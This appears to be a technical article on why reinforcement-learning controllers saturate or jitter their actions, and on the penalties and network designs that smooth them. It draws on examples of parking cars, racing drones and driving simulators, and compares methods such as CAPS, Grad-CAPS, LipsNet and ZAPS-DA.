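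The saturated agent also jittered on this task. With the bonus before squashing, actions jumped directly from near one limit to near the other 4.7 times per second, compared with 0.8 without a bonus and 0.06 with the bonus after squashing. Removing the randomness lowered the first rate to 2.3, so much of the jumping came from the mean.

Like measuring entropy after squashing, a direct penalty on the size of the mean can keep it inside the range. He and colleagues trained two more versions of the Dog-Stand agent without the entropy bonus, adding a different penalty of this kind to each policy's training loss. The share near a limit fell to 0.20% with one penalty and 2.49% with the other, both lower than with the bonus.

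The second penalty and the bonus after squashing produced nearly the same means, with average sizes of 0.475 and 0.489. But the policy trained with the penalty was only about half as wide, and it earned 465 points, against 594 with the bonus. Three training runs are too few to rank the methods by return, and on MyoLeg the agent without any bonus did best.

These results cover only a bonus weight of 0.001 and policies whose spread does not vary with the state. He et al. also note that the version of PPO in Brax, a widely used simulator, already measures entropy after squashing rather than before.

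### When dropping the bonus makes saturation worse

SAC has measured entropy after squashing since it was introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). If the derivation above is right, removing the entropy bonus from SAC should remove an inward pull on the means and let them drift outward.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, removed the entropy term from SAC and explored with fixed noise instead, with a standard deviation of 0.3. On a simulated humanoid, most of the means they examined were well beyond ±10 before squashing, and the actions stayed at their limits. At a mean of 10, even a draw three standard deviations lower changes the squashed action by less than a ten-millionth, so the agent had effectively stopped exploring. It performed much worse than ordinary SAC, whose means mostly stayed within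 ±1.5.

On a two-legged walker, however, the means stayed mostly within ±1 and the returns were similar with or without the entropy term. The outward drift therefore depends on the task as well as the method.

To reduce saturation, the researchers divided the network's outputs by their average size whenever that average exceeded 1. This matched SAC's performance without an entropy term, including on the humanoid. The humanoid's saturated actions had been a training failure, since an agent with smaller outputs did far better on the same reward.

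An agent can also saturate most of its actions and fail completely. Of the two humanoid-maze agents mentioned earlier, one saturated 0.7% of its action components and the other 92.3%. Both use SAC with the same training budget and differ mainly in how the policy receives information about the goal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* reports that the less saturated agent reached the goal in 8.4% of its final test episodes and the more saturated one in none.

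In the hardest maze for the four-legged robot, by contrast, the more saturated agent reached the goal slightly more often (16.1% of episodes versus 12.2%), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

### A parking agent with a known optimum

The best controller for moving the car in the least time is known, and it keeps its actions at their limits, so the question here is whether the training method causes too *little* saturation.

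The way SAC trains its policy gives a reason to expect this. SAC trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that follows each action, and adjusts the policy to raise that estimate. The policy outputs u, but the critic evaluates a = tanh u. By the chain rule, the training signal for u is the critic's slope with respect to a, multiplied by 1 − a². This factor is 1 in the middle of the range, 0.19 at an action of 0.9, 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999. The signal therefore nearly disappears close to the limits, even if the critic's estimate still rises towards them.

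The distances in u also grow as the action nears its limit. Raising the action from 0.9 to 0.99 requires raising u from 1.47 to 2.65, an increase that would take the action from 0 to 0.83.

Lin (2025), in *Beyond Distributions*, finds that in about 40% of SAC's training steps on a simulated running robot, actions cluster where this gradient vanishes, and attributes unstable training to the squashing. Lin's alternative builds actions from directions on a sphere and scored 37.6% higher than SAC on a four-legged robot. The method also changes how the agent explores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gradient alone.

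*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) tests the gradient more directly. It adds a term to the policy's loss that passes the critic's slope to u without the factor 1 − a². At an action of 0.99, this makes the gradient reaching u 51 times as strong as before.

The car starts up to 1 metre from the spot, moving at up to 0.5 metres per second, and chooses an action every 0.05 seconds. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score. An episode ends when the position and velocity are both within 0.1 of zero, or after 200 steps. Training adds a reward for progress that doesn't change the best policy, but the scores below exclude it. The scores are averages over ten training runs of 40,000 steps, and the first row shows a controller that follows the optimal switching rule.

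| Controller | Return | Episodes that reach the spot | Actions of at least 0.9 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal switching rule | −30.3 | – | – |
| Ordinary SAC | −31.6 | 100% | 32% |
| SAC with the extra term | −195.5 | 2% | 99% |
| SAC with the extra term only between 0.9 and 0.999 | −108.6 | 58% | 5% |

The ordinary agent needed only 4% more steps than the optimal rule, although fewer than a third of its actions were near a limit. Its score matches that of a controller that switches at the right moments but uses 90% of the thrust. This agrees with the earlier calculation that capping the thrust at 90% adds about 5% to the travel time. One action in twenty was above 0.97 in size, or nearly full thrust, so the vanishing gradient had not kept the agent away from the limits.

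The agent with the extra term was much closer to the optimal controller in how often its actions saturated, but it almost never parked. Its return was close to the worst possible, −200.

### Why the extra term failed

A small factor on the critic's signal slows the policy's approach to a limit but doesn't change where the critic's slope and the entropy bonus balance. Suppose the policy has little spread, the critic's slope is a constant q > 0, and the entropy bonus has weight α. The critic then pushes u outward by q(1 − a²), and the bonus pulls it inward by 2αa. The two balance at an action of 0.905 if α is a tenth of q, and at 0.990 if α is a hundredth of q. The ordinary agent's actions are therefore moderate partly because of the bonus, and a smaller weight would bring them closer to the limit.

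The extra term adds q to the outward push, which becomes q(2 − a²). This is always greater than q, while the inward pull is never more than 2α. If α is less than half of q, there is no balance point, and u keeps growing as long as the critic's slope keeps its sign. The extra term therefore changes the objective as well as speeding up training.

SAC usually adjusts α automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy falls below a target. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) sets this target at −1 per action component, which is the entropy of a uniform draw from an interval 0.37 wide when the full action range is 2 wide. Shamass reports that α did rise to counter the extra term, but this did not prevent saturation on the parking task.

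None of this explains why the car failed to park, since the optimal controller is also always at a limit. Shamass argues that switching is the hard part of a bang-bang problem, and that a term rewarding the policy for staying at a limit discourages it. This is plausible but incomplete, because the extra term pushes towards whichever limit the critic's slope points to. With an accurate critic, it would push towards thrust on one side of the switching curve and braking on the other. The critic was presumably wrong in many states, perhaps because an agent stuck at one limit rarely tries anything else. The experiment did not test this, nor does it explain why the restricted version had so few saturated actions.

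If the car on the 1-metre trip thrusts for 1.1 seconds instead of 1 and drives perfectly from then on, it stops 0.21 metres past the spot, comes back, and arrives after 3.12 seconds instead of 2. Switching a tenth of a second late therefore adds 56% to the time, about ten times as much as reducing the thrust by a tenth.

The earlier approximation, that a slightly mistimed switch adds very little time, assumes that the shortest possible remaining time changes smoothly with the state, which isn't true here. Stopping d metres past the spot adds 2√d seconds, so even 1 centimetre adds 0.2 seconds. Shamass's car only has to come within 0.1 of the target, so on the 1-metre trip it can switch one time step late and still succeed, but not two.

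Other work on the same car also finds that accuracy matters most near the switching curve. *Time-optimal neural feedback control of nilpotent systems as a binary classification problem* (2025) trains a network to classify states by whether the optimal action is +1 or −1. Every optimal path ends by following the boundary between the two groups to the target, so errors there affect every trip. The network is also least confident at the boundary. *Error whitening* (2026) compares methods for training a network to estimate the value of each action. Away from the curve, errors in these values don't change the chosen action as long as the better action still has the higher value. The network trained with Gauss-Newton had its lowest error near the curve, while the one trained with Newton's method chose the wrong action over a larger area.

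### From the toy car to simulated driving

Shamass also tried the restricted version of the extra term in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where emergency braking seems a natural use for extreme actions. The agent first learned to drive in light traffic, where it succeeded in about 92% of test drives, and then trained in heavier traffic. With the usual automatic entropy bonus, the extra term lowered the return from 161.6 to 154.7. Collisions fell from 39% to 31% of drives, but the share of drives in which the car left the road rose from 10% to 17%.

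With the entropy bonus switched off, the extra term raised the return from 138.1 to 151.2. That is still less than the ordinary agent's return with the bonus on, so the term may only have recovered part of what was lost by removing the bonus.

The driving comparisons mostly rest on a single pair of training runs, and in heavier traffic all the agents got worse as training went on. The parking result is better supported, with ten pairs of runs and a large difference, but the task has only one action and two state components, and the training budget was short. Shamass tested the extra term only at full strength, so a weaker version might do less harm. Shamass also suggests a Beta policy as a better direction, since it would avoid the tanh gradient, but didn't test one.

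## Racing drones, where running near the limit is the goal

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. Its designers want it to use nearly all its thrust, so we should expect saturated actions, as in the least-time parking problem. But a real drone never behaves exactly like the model behind its controller, and a motor at full power can't push harder to correct an error.

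### Why fast flight needs full thrust

If a drone could accelerate equally well in every direction, its fastest flight between two resting points would be bang-bang like the car's trip, as *CPC* (2020) notes. But a quadrotor, which has four rotors, can push only along its own upward axis. To brake, it must first tilt backward by running the rotors on one side faster than those on the other, so some rotors must drop below full thrust while it turns. *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2021) criticizes earlier planners for limiting total thrust and turning rates, because the real limit is on each rotor's thrust.

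In the model that Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, use at TU Delft, the speed ω of a rotor follows

dω/dt = (ω_c − ω)/τ

where ω_c is the speed that the motor command calls for and τ is about 25 milliseconds. Thrust is not linear in ω, but ω is now part of the state, and the controller chooses only ω_c, which enters linearly. The sign rule therefore applies to each motor command in a least-time flight.

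### No thrust left for corrections

Suppose each rotor can produce at most 1 unit of thrust, and a gust starts to roll the drone. To stop the roll, each of the two left rotors has to produce 0.2 units more thrust than each of the two right ones. At 80% thrust, the controller can set the left rotors to 0.9 and the right ones to 0.7, and the total stays at 3.2. At full thrust, it can't raise the left rotors, so it has to lower the right ones to 0.8. The total then falls from 4 to 3.6, which is 10% less than the drone needs to stay on course.

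An error in the model can do the same. Suppose the plan calls for full thrust, which should accelerate the drone at 30 metres per second squared, but a weak battery reduces thrust by 5%. The controller can't make up the difference, and after one second the drone is 0.75 metres from where it should be, which is enough to miss the opening of a gate 1.5 metres wide.

### Planned trajectories against a learned policy

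*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, University of Zurich, 2023) compares three controllers on the same track. *Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest flight in advance, which takes hours, and then tries to keep the drone at each planned point at the planned time. *Contouring control* follows a planned path but adjusts the timing during the flight. The third is a PPO policy. Its reward at each step is the distance gained towards the next gate, minus 0.01 times the drone's turning rate, with a penalty for crashing and a bonus for finishing.

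The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three controllers were designed with the simple model. Even when tested on that model, trajectory tracking failed in more than half of its flights, because the tests added a delay, random starting positions and small variations in thrust and drag. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking. Earlier researchers had made the method work by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. All their flights succeeded, but a lap took 6.12 seconds, 14% longer than with the learned policy.

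The learned policy needed no such margin. Song and colleagues trained it on the full thrust range and also flew it on a drone whose maximum thrust was 12 times its weight. The drone reached 100% throttle and 108 kilometres per hour, and completed all 15 laps.

Two further experiments suggest that the objective contributed more to this reliability than the method of optimization did. When Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to follow the planned trajectory, it also failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained with the progress reward succeeded there, even without training on drones with varied properties.

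A tracking controller has to reach each point at a set time, so if it falls behind while already using full thrust, it can't catch up. A policy rewarded for progress can arrive late or take a different line. The policy also flew closer to the centres of the gates, which left it some room for error in space and time even when it had no thrust to spare.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system the same Zurich group built. Song and colleagues had used external cameras to track their drone, but Swift relied on its own sensors. In June 2022 it raced three human champions through seven gates and won 15 of 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*. A Japanese summary from NEDO adds that Swift's fastest lap was half a second quicker than the best human lap,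 but the humans adapted better to unfamiliar conditions, such as very bright lighting.

### Who decides which motor saturates

Both Zurich policies output a total thrust and three turning rates, which a separate *inner controller* converts into motor commands. A saturated action therefore commands the maximum thrust or turning rate, but it doesn't show what each motor is doing. One motor may reach its limit even when no component of the action is saturated, for example when the policy commands fairly high thrust and a sharp turn at the same time.

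Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues at TU Delft compared a network trained to command rotor speeds directly with one that commands thrust and turning rates (*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, 2023). The second network relies on an inner controller that needs spare thrust to correct disturbances, so they capped that network's thrust at about 1.5 times the drone's weight and its turning rates at 3 radians per second. They based these caps on the fastest stable flights they could achieve.

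| Six laps | Direct motor commands | Thrust and turning rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15.75 s | 17.14 s |
| Real flights, average of five | 17.35 s | 17.40 s |

Direct control, without the caps, took 8% less time in simulation but only 0.3% less in real flight. Ferede and colleagues suggest that errors in their model of the motors explain much of this difference. The remaining advantage came mainly from the first lap, when the drone accelerates from a hover.

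### The win in Abu Dhabi

In April 2025, TU Delft's MonoRace system won a competition in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then a knockout tournament that included human pilots. The drone had to complete two laps through 11 gates, using one camera and its motion sensors. A small neural network sent a command to each of the four motors 500 times per second and could take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

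MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. It won the final, but the published results don't include a time for either drone in that race. Its human opponents in the last two rounds had best times of 19.71 and 20.74 seconds in their other heats.

An early version of the network switched the motors "almost exclusively" between their minimum and maximum, and the motors overheated. Bahnam and colleagues therefore added an *action-rate penalty* on the change between successive actions. It applies only to the part of each motor's change that exceeds a threshold. They also tried penalizing commands below half power, but this was less effective.

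The action-rate penalty was mild. M17, the network that won the competition's time trial, had a penalty weight of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.3. A jump from zero to full power in one training step therefore reduced its reward by 0.005 × 0.7 = 0.0035 points, which equals the reward for flying 3.5 millimetres towards a gate. The fastest network, M16, had a weight of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5, so the same jump reduced its reward by 0.05 points. But M16 could avoid the penalty by spreading the jump over two training steps, which together last 20 milliseconds, less than the 25-millisecond lag of the motors. Staying at a limit incurred no penalty for either network, so the penalty discouraged abrupt switching much more than saturation.

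The other four networks had no action-rate penalty, and all were slower. This doesn't show that the penalty made the drone faster, because the networks differed in many other ways. For example, the simulator varied several of the drone's properties, including the maximum rotor speed, less during M16's training than during the others'. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) finds that drone controllers trained without such variation fail on real drones, and that more variation makes controllers more robust but slower. Varied training therefore works somewhat like a thrust margin, though it doesn't forbid full thrust.

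Flying near the motors' limits also overloaded a sensor. Thrust of up to 7 g, together with vibration, pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g range, and the drone lost track of its position. This caused both crashes in M17's seven flights. The remedy replaced the faulty readings with predictions from the drone's model, without reducing the thrust.

### From camera images to motor commands

*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025), also from TU Delft, describes a system trained to go from processed camera images to motor commands without a separate position estimator. Its policies also often became nearly bang-bang, which Verraest and colleagues say can be optimal in simulation but overheats or even burns real motors.

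They left the reward unchanged and added a smoothness term, the *policy-loss penalty*, to the policy's training loss. It is 0.002 times the squared change in the policy's mean action from one step to the next. The penalty applies only to the mean because penalizing the randomly drawn actions would oppose the random exploration that the training method encourages. During flights the drone executes the mean. With this penalty it still reached 21 metres per second and 6 g.

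The descriptions of these policies as nearly bang-bang don't give the share of commands near a limit, so they can't be compared with the 89% in the muscle experiment. They also refer to policies before the smoothness terms took effect. The throttle record from Song and colleagues shows that the drone reached full throttle, but not how long each motor stayed at its limit.

### What happens when the thrust margin shrinks

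In *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026) tested a thrust margin on a 38-gram drone. Their policies command total thrust and turning rates. By default, the drone's software limits commanded thrust to 0.732 newtons, about twice the drone's weight. This limit leaves the motors some room to correct the drone's tilt. The researchers raised it by 25%, to 0.916 newtons, and trained new policies. One version also received the battery voltage, which affects how much thrust the motors can deliver.

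| Test | Default limit | Higher limit | Higher limit and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on a circle at 3.84 m/s | 14.3 cm | 8.5 cm | 7.2 cm |
| Time for 20 laps | 106.2 s | 99.8 s | 95.2 s |

The higher limit reduced the race time by 6%, and the voltage reading brought the total reduction to 10%. None of the drones crashed in 27 races. The reward for racing penalized fast turning but not changes in the action.

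In the circle test, the default thrust limit kept thrust available for correcting the drone's tilt, but at the higher speed it left too little for keeping the drone on the circle. Without drag, flying around a circle of radius 1 metre at 3.36 metres per second takes 0.57 newtons of thrust. That leaves 22% of the default limit for corrections, and all three policies had an average error of about 4 centimetres. At 3.84 metres per second, the circle takes 0.67 newtons, which leaves only 8%.

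Raising the limit did not always help. At 4.08 metres per second, the policy with the higher limit but no voltage reading did worse than the one with the default limit, while the policy with the reading did best. The real motors saturated more than the simulated ones in this test. A higher limit lets the policy command more thrust, but the battery and motors may not be able to supply it.

### Are the extremes a mistake?

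Extreme motor commands are largely correct when the objective is to fly a course in the least time. The theory predicts them, and the small drone raced faster when its policy could command more thrust. The training method may still have added to the switching. M16 and M17 both used PPO with an entropy bonus, a combination that caused much of the saturation in the muscle experiment, and nobody has separated the effect of the objective from that of the training method for these drones.

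The overheating happened because neither TU Delft reward included a penalty for the heat that switching produces. The smoothness terms are a rough substitute for that penalty.

Trajectory tracking at full thrust is the clearest example of a correct solution that leaves too little thrust in reserve. It produced the fastest laps in the simple simulator, but small errors were enough to make it fail. One remedy is to lower the thrust limit, and another is to use a policy that can change its path. SkyDreamer, for example, estimates the highest rotor speed the drone's battery still allows and changes its route as that speed falls.

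How much reserve a drone should keep also depends on how bad a crash is compared with a slow time. TU Delft's most reliable network, M23, succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, but its best time was between 23 and 24 seconds. The team used faster networks against the human pilots because the best times of the last two opponents would have beaten M23.

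## A drone with jittery motors, and penalties that smooth the policy

The racing drones overheated because their policies switched the motors between minimum and maximum power, though this suited the goal of flying fast. A drone at Boston University had the same trouble on a task that needs only mild commands. Its controller, Neuroflight, is a neural network that takes the pilot's desired turning rates about three axes and sets the motors to produce them. Its developers trained it with PPO in a simulator, using a reward they had tuned at length to encourage smooth control.

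In the simulator, the network followed the pilot's commands well. On the real drone, its motor commands oscillated so fast that the motors overheated or the drone became unflyable, and the extra power use shortened flights. Only a handful of the trained networks were safe to fly. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes these problems and proposes Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which adds two penalties to the policy's training loss. The temporal penalty applies when actions differ between successive states, and the spatial penalty applies when they differ between nearly identical states.

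The table gives their results from real flights. The first row shows results for a PID controller, the standard formula for such jobs, which involves no learning. The last three rows are averages over ten training runs.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
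| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both penalties (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% and the smoothness score by 96%. The tracking error rose by 79%, but Mysore and colleagues consider an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS networks could fly, and they needed a tenth as much training data as Neuroflight.

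The PID controller followed the pilot's commands more closely than any of the networks and drew about a third as much current as Neuroflight. So most of the saving came from fixing a problem that a conventional controller doesn't have.

The flights also don't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the CAPS networks had a much simpler reward than Neuroflight, based on tracking error and a minimum thrust. A comparison in simulation isolated that effect by using tracking error as the only reward both with and without CAPS. PPO followed the commands about equally well in both cases, but with CAPS the motors never used more than 20% of their range.

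### Why training leaves the jitter in

*ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) attributes the jitter to the machine's inertia, which filters out fast changes. A jittery sequence of commands and a smooth one with the same average lead to nearly the same states, so the critic gives them nearly the same value, and training does not favor the smooth one. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks were more prone to jitter when they acted much faster than the machine could respond.

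But inertia can't be the whole explanation. Mysore and colleagues built a toy task in which an agent follows a target along a line. Each action is the distance the agent moves, so the best action equals the remaining gap. The agents instead learned something close to a two-valued rule, overshooting the target and coming back. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents pick up this oscillation early in training and can't unlearn it. With CAPS, the actions came much closer to the ideal, which is a straight-line function of the gap. The extreme actions here were a training failure, because a better policy with moderate actions was available.

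### The two penalties in numbers

Let π(s) be the action the policy chooses in state s. The CAPS penalties are

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖
L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

where s_t and s_{t+1} are successive states, s̄_t is s_t plus random noise from a normal distribution, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. Training maximizes the usual policy objective minus λ_T L_T and λ_S L_S, with both penalties averaged over many states. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much smoothness counts.

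Suppose a controller with one motor sets its action to 4e, where e is the tracking error in suitable units. If e is 0.10 now and 0.05 at the next step, the actions are 0.40 and 0.20, so L_T is 0.20. If the random noise turns 0.10 into 0.12, the action becomes 0.48 and L_S is 0.08. With both weights at 1, the total penalty is 0.28. A controller that uses 2e would halve the penalty to 0.14, but it corrects errors more slowly. It therefore scores higher on the full objective only if the slower correction lowers the rest of the objective by less than 0.14.

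A controller that gives full thrust for every positive error and full reverse for every negative one outputs an action of 1 at errors of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.12, so both penalties are zero. They are nonzero only near the switch. If e goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the action jumps from 1 to −1 and L_T is 2.

With a single action, the average of L_T along a flight is the total variation per step, so the temporal penalty resembles the total-variation costs of classical control. CAPS, however, leaves the reward unchanged. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, explain why this can help. A penalty in the policy's loss acts on the policy directly, whereas a penalty in the reward influences it only through the critic, which must first learn from many samples how rough actions affect the return. In their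 simulated highway driving, raising the weight of a reward penalty soon made the driving worse, while policy-loss penalties made the actions smoother without worsening the driving over the range they tried.

The direct route also has a drawback. The critic's estimates leave out future roughness, so the agent has no incentive to steer towards states where it could act smoothly later.

### The smoothness score

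To compare methods, Mysore and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which breaks a record of actions into waves of different frequencies. Their score is

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) × (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + M_n f_n)

where M_i is the amplitude of the wave with frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies, and f_s is the number of actions per second. A wave adds more to the score the larger and faster it is. A constant action has no waves and scores zero, whether it is constant at zero or at a limit.

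The score doesn't always agree with simpler measures. One of the two 100-step runs from the background section switches once from +1 to −1, and the other flickers between 0.45 and 0.55. The flickering run has the larger average change per step, but with n = 50 it scores about 0.001, while the single-switch run scores about 0.015. An abrupt jump contains waves of every frequency, and the transform treats the record as repeating, so it also counts a jump from the end back to the start. A lower score can therefore mean smaller movements as well as slower ones.

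### Which states should get similar actions

The spatial penalty assumes that nearby states deserve similar actions, which is sometimes wrong. In the parking problem, two states on either side of the switching curve can be a millimetre apart and need opposite actions. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, makes a more general form of this objection, that an extremely smooth policy may be unable to express the best behaviour. L2C2 therefore adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the motion. Where CAPS adds noise of the same size everywhere, L2C2 picks the comparison state as

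s̃_t = s_t + u(s_{t+1} − s_t)

where u is a random multiplier. A car that acts every 0.05 seconds moves 5 centimetres per step at 1 metre per second and 5 millimetres at a tenth of that speed. The neighbourhood shrinks in the same proportion, so the penalty permits sharper distinctions when the car is moving slowly.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that both methods use made-up states the agent may never encounter. Their method, ASAP, counts two states as similar if they could both have followed the same previous state. Listing all such states is impractical, so the network gets a second output that predicts the next action from the previous state, and the penalty pulls the actual action towards the prediction. If the agent is equally likely to reach a state where it would choose 0.2 or one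 where it would choose 0.6, the prediction settles near 0.4, and the penalty pulls both actions towards that value.

The temporal penalty has a similar weakness, because it discourages every change, including the ones the task needs. *Grad-CAPS*, from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), penalizes changes in the change instead. If d₁ and d₂ are two successive changes in the action, the version that Kwak and Hwang use is the square of

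(d₂ − d₁) / (tanh(d₁ + d₂) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a steady ramp of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, both changes are 0.1 and the numerator is zero, although CAPS would charge 0.1 for each step. For a zigzag of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, the changes are 0.2 and −0.2. The numerator is then −0.4 and the denominator is only ε, so the penalty is enormous. In two tests of following a reference signal, Grad-CAPS earned average rewards of about −14, against −18.6 and −20.7 for CAPS. CAPS had the smallest action changes, but it smoothed away movements that the signal required.

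ASAP uses the Grad-CAPS term as its temporal penalty. In Kwak and Hwang's tests on six simulated tasks, it lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC. The returns mostly held up, but PPO's return on the one-legged Hopper fell from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suggest that the penalty over-smoothed states where the robot has to react fast.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

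Another approach is to build the limit into the network. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) attributes fluctuating actions to policy networks whose Lipschitz constant is too high.

*TACO* (2025), on acrobatic drone flight, bounds the constant layer by layer, by limiting each layer of the network to amplifying differences by at most k. The usual activation functions between layers don't amplify differences, so a network of L layers amplifies them by at most k^L, apart from fixed scaling at the input and output. Three layers with k = 1.5 amplify differences by at most 3.4. The same limit applies in every state, even where the task needs a sharp response.

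LipsNet lets the limit vary from state to state. To do this, it must compute the policy's *Jacobian*, the table of slopes for how much each action changes with each input, every time the robot acts. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes the Jacobian during training. It also adds a trainable filter that removes noisy frequencies from the observations before they reach the rest of the network, because a policy with a moderate slope still jitters if its input does.

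Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, put the filters inside the neurons. In their network, SmODE, the activity x of a neuron follows

dx/dt = f(g − x)

where f is positive and both f and g depend on the neuron's inputs and current activity. The neuron moves towards g at a speed set by f. Suppose f is 10 per second and g jumps from 0 to 1. After a tenth of a second, x has covered 63% of the distance, but if g jumps back after a hundredth of a second, x has reached only 0.095. Brief disturbances therefore barely get through. A small f filters more but responds more slowly, so SmODE learns when to use a larger one.

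In a simulated lane-change task with very noisy observations, SmODE reduced the average change between successive actions by 82% compared with an ordinary network, from 0.964 to 0.176. LipsNet reduced it to 0.221. SmODE also followed the path much better than the ordinary network. The benefit was smaller on a simulated humanoid with mild noise, where the average change fell from 0.62 to 0.45 and the return was slightly lower (10,819 against 10,892). SmODE took two to three times as long to train.

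### Filtering the output, and the cost in delay

Filtering the policy's output, for example by executing the average of the last w actions, would be simpler than changing the policy, but that average lags behind the policy by (w − 1)/2 steps. Shamass calculates that a filter strong enough to match the smoothing of ZAPS-DA, described below, would delay the steering of a simulated car by about 0.84 seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels almost 12 metres in that time.

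A filter's delay also changes the system the policy has learned to control. When Mysore and colleagues put filters on a trained network in their toy task, two types of filter caused overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the agent lose control completely. If the agent instead trains with the filter in place, the next state depends on earlier actions that it can't observe, so it needs a record of them as an extra input. Mysore and colleagues got this to work on simple tasks but not on the drone.

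ZAPS-DA avoids most of the delay by filtering only during training. The main policy learns with ordinary SAC. A program then smooths its recorded actions by fitting a parabola to each stretch of up to 17 steps and taking the parabola's value at the middle step. This value doesn't lag because the fit uses actions from both before and after that step. A controller on the road doesn't have the later actions, so Shamass trains a second network to predict the smoothed action from the current observation alone, and this network drives the car. The prediction is possible to the extent that the current situation determines the general course of the next few actions. The second network's steering lagged by about one step, or 0.1 seconds.

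The table compares the methods in the MetaDrive simulator, using three training runs per method. Jitter here is the mean squared difference between the steering command and its moving average. CAPS appears twice, once with SAC's automatic entropy weight and once with a fixed one.

| Method | Reward | Drives that arrive | Drives that crash | Steering jitter reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
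| SAC | 252 | 83% | 9% | – |
| CAPS, automatic entropy weight | 292 | 93% | 7% | 2.0 |
| CAPS, fixed entropy weight | 282 | 86% | 12% | 3.2 |
| ZAPS-DA | 251 | 80% | 14% | 14.7 |

ZAPS-DA had by far the smoothest steering, and CAPS with automatic entropy had the best average driving results. In a separate comparison, ZAPS-DA reduced the reward by 6.3%. It crashed at a higher rate than plain SAC in all three runs, and Shamass treats the increase as real.

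This is probably because smoothing weakens sudden braking. Shamass used a shorter window for the throttle and brake, 7 steps instead of 17. Widening it to 17 raised the crash rate to 39%, compared with 13% for the unfiltered policy from the same training run. Some of the abrupt commands were needed to avoid other cars, and the filter smooths them along with the jitter.

Shamass also had difficulty running CAPS with SAC's automatic entropy weight. The smoothness penalty made the policy less random, SAC raised the entropy weight to compensate, and the weight grew until training failed. CAPS worked only with a penalty about a hundred times weaker than the published setting. ZAPS-DA avoids this problem because its smoothing isn't part of the main policy's training. All these results come from driving simulators, so they don't show how the method would affect a real steering motor.

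### Can the temporal penalty do both jobs?

Most of the penalty methods combine a spatial and a temporal term. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a temporal term alone is enough. Its method is CATS, short for "Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness".

They begin by splitting the change in the action into two parts. A robot observes its state s plus some noise ε. If J is the policy's Jacobian, then

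da/dt = J ds/dt + J dε/dt

The first part comes from the robot's own motion and the second from the noise. Suppose a policy's slope is 2 for position and 10 for velocity. If the robot moves at a steady 0.1 units per second, only its position changes, and the action changes at a rate of 0.2. If noise makes the velocity reading drift at the same rate, the action changes at a rate of 1.0. A temporal penalty on clean data would penalize only the 0.2, so earlier methods added a spatial penalty, which limits the slope in every direction.

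A spatial penalty also limits slopes that the policy needs. Ahn and colleagues therefore ask how much protection against noise the temporal penalty provides by itself. They square the differences and define

L_T = the average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²
L_S = the average of ‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖²

Here μ is the policy's mean action, s′ is the state that follows s, and u and v are two independently drawn states that lead to the same next state. L_S is provably at most 2L_T.

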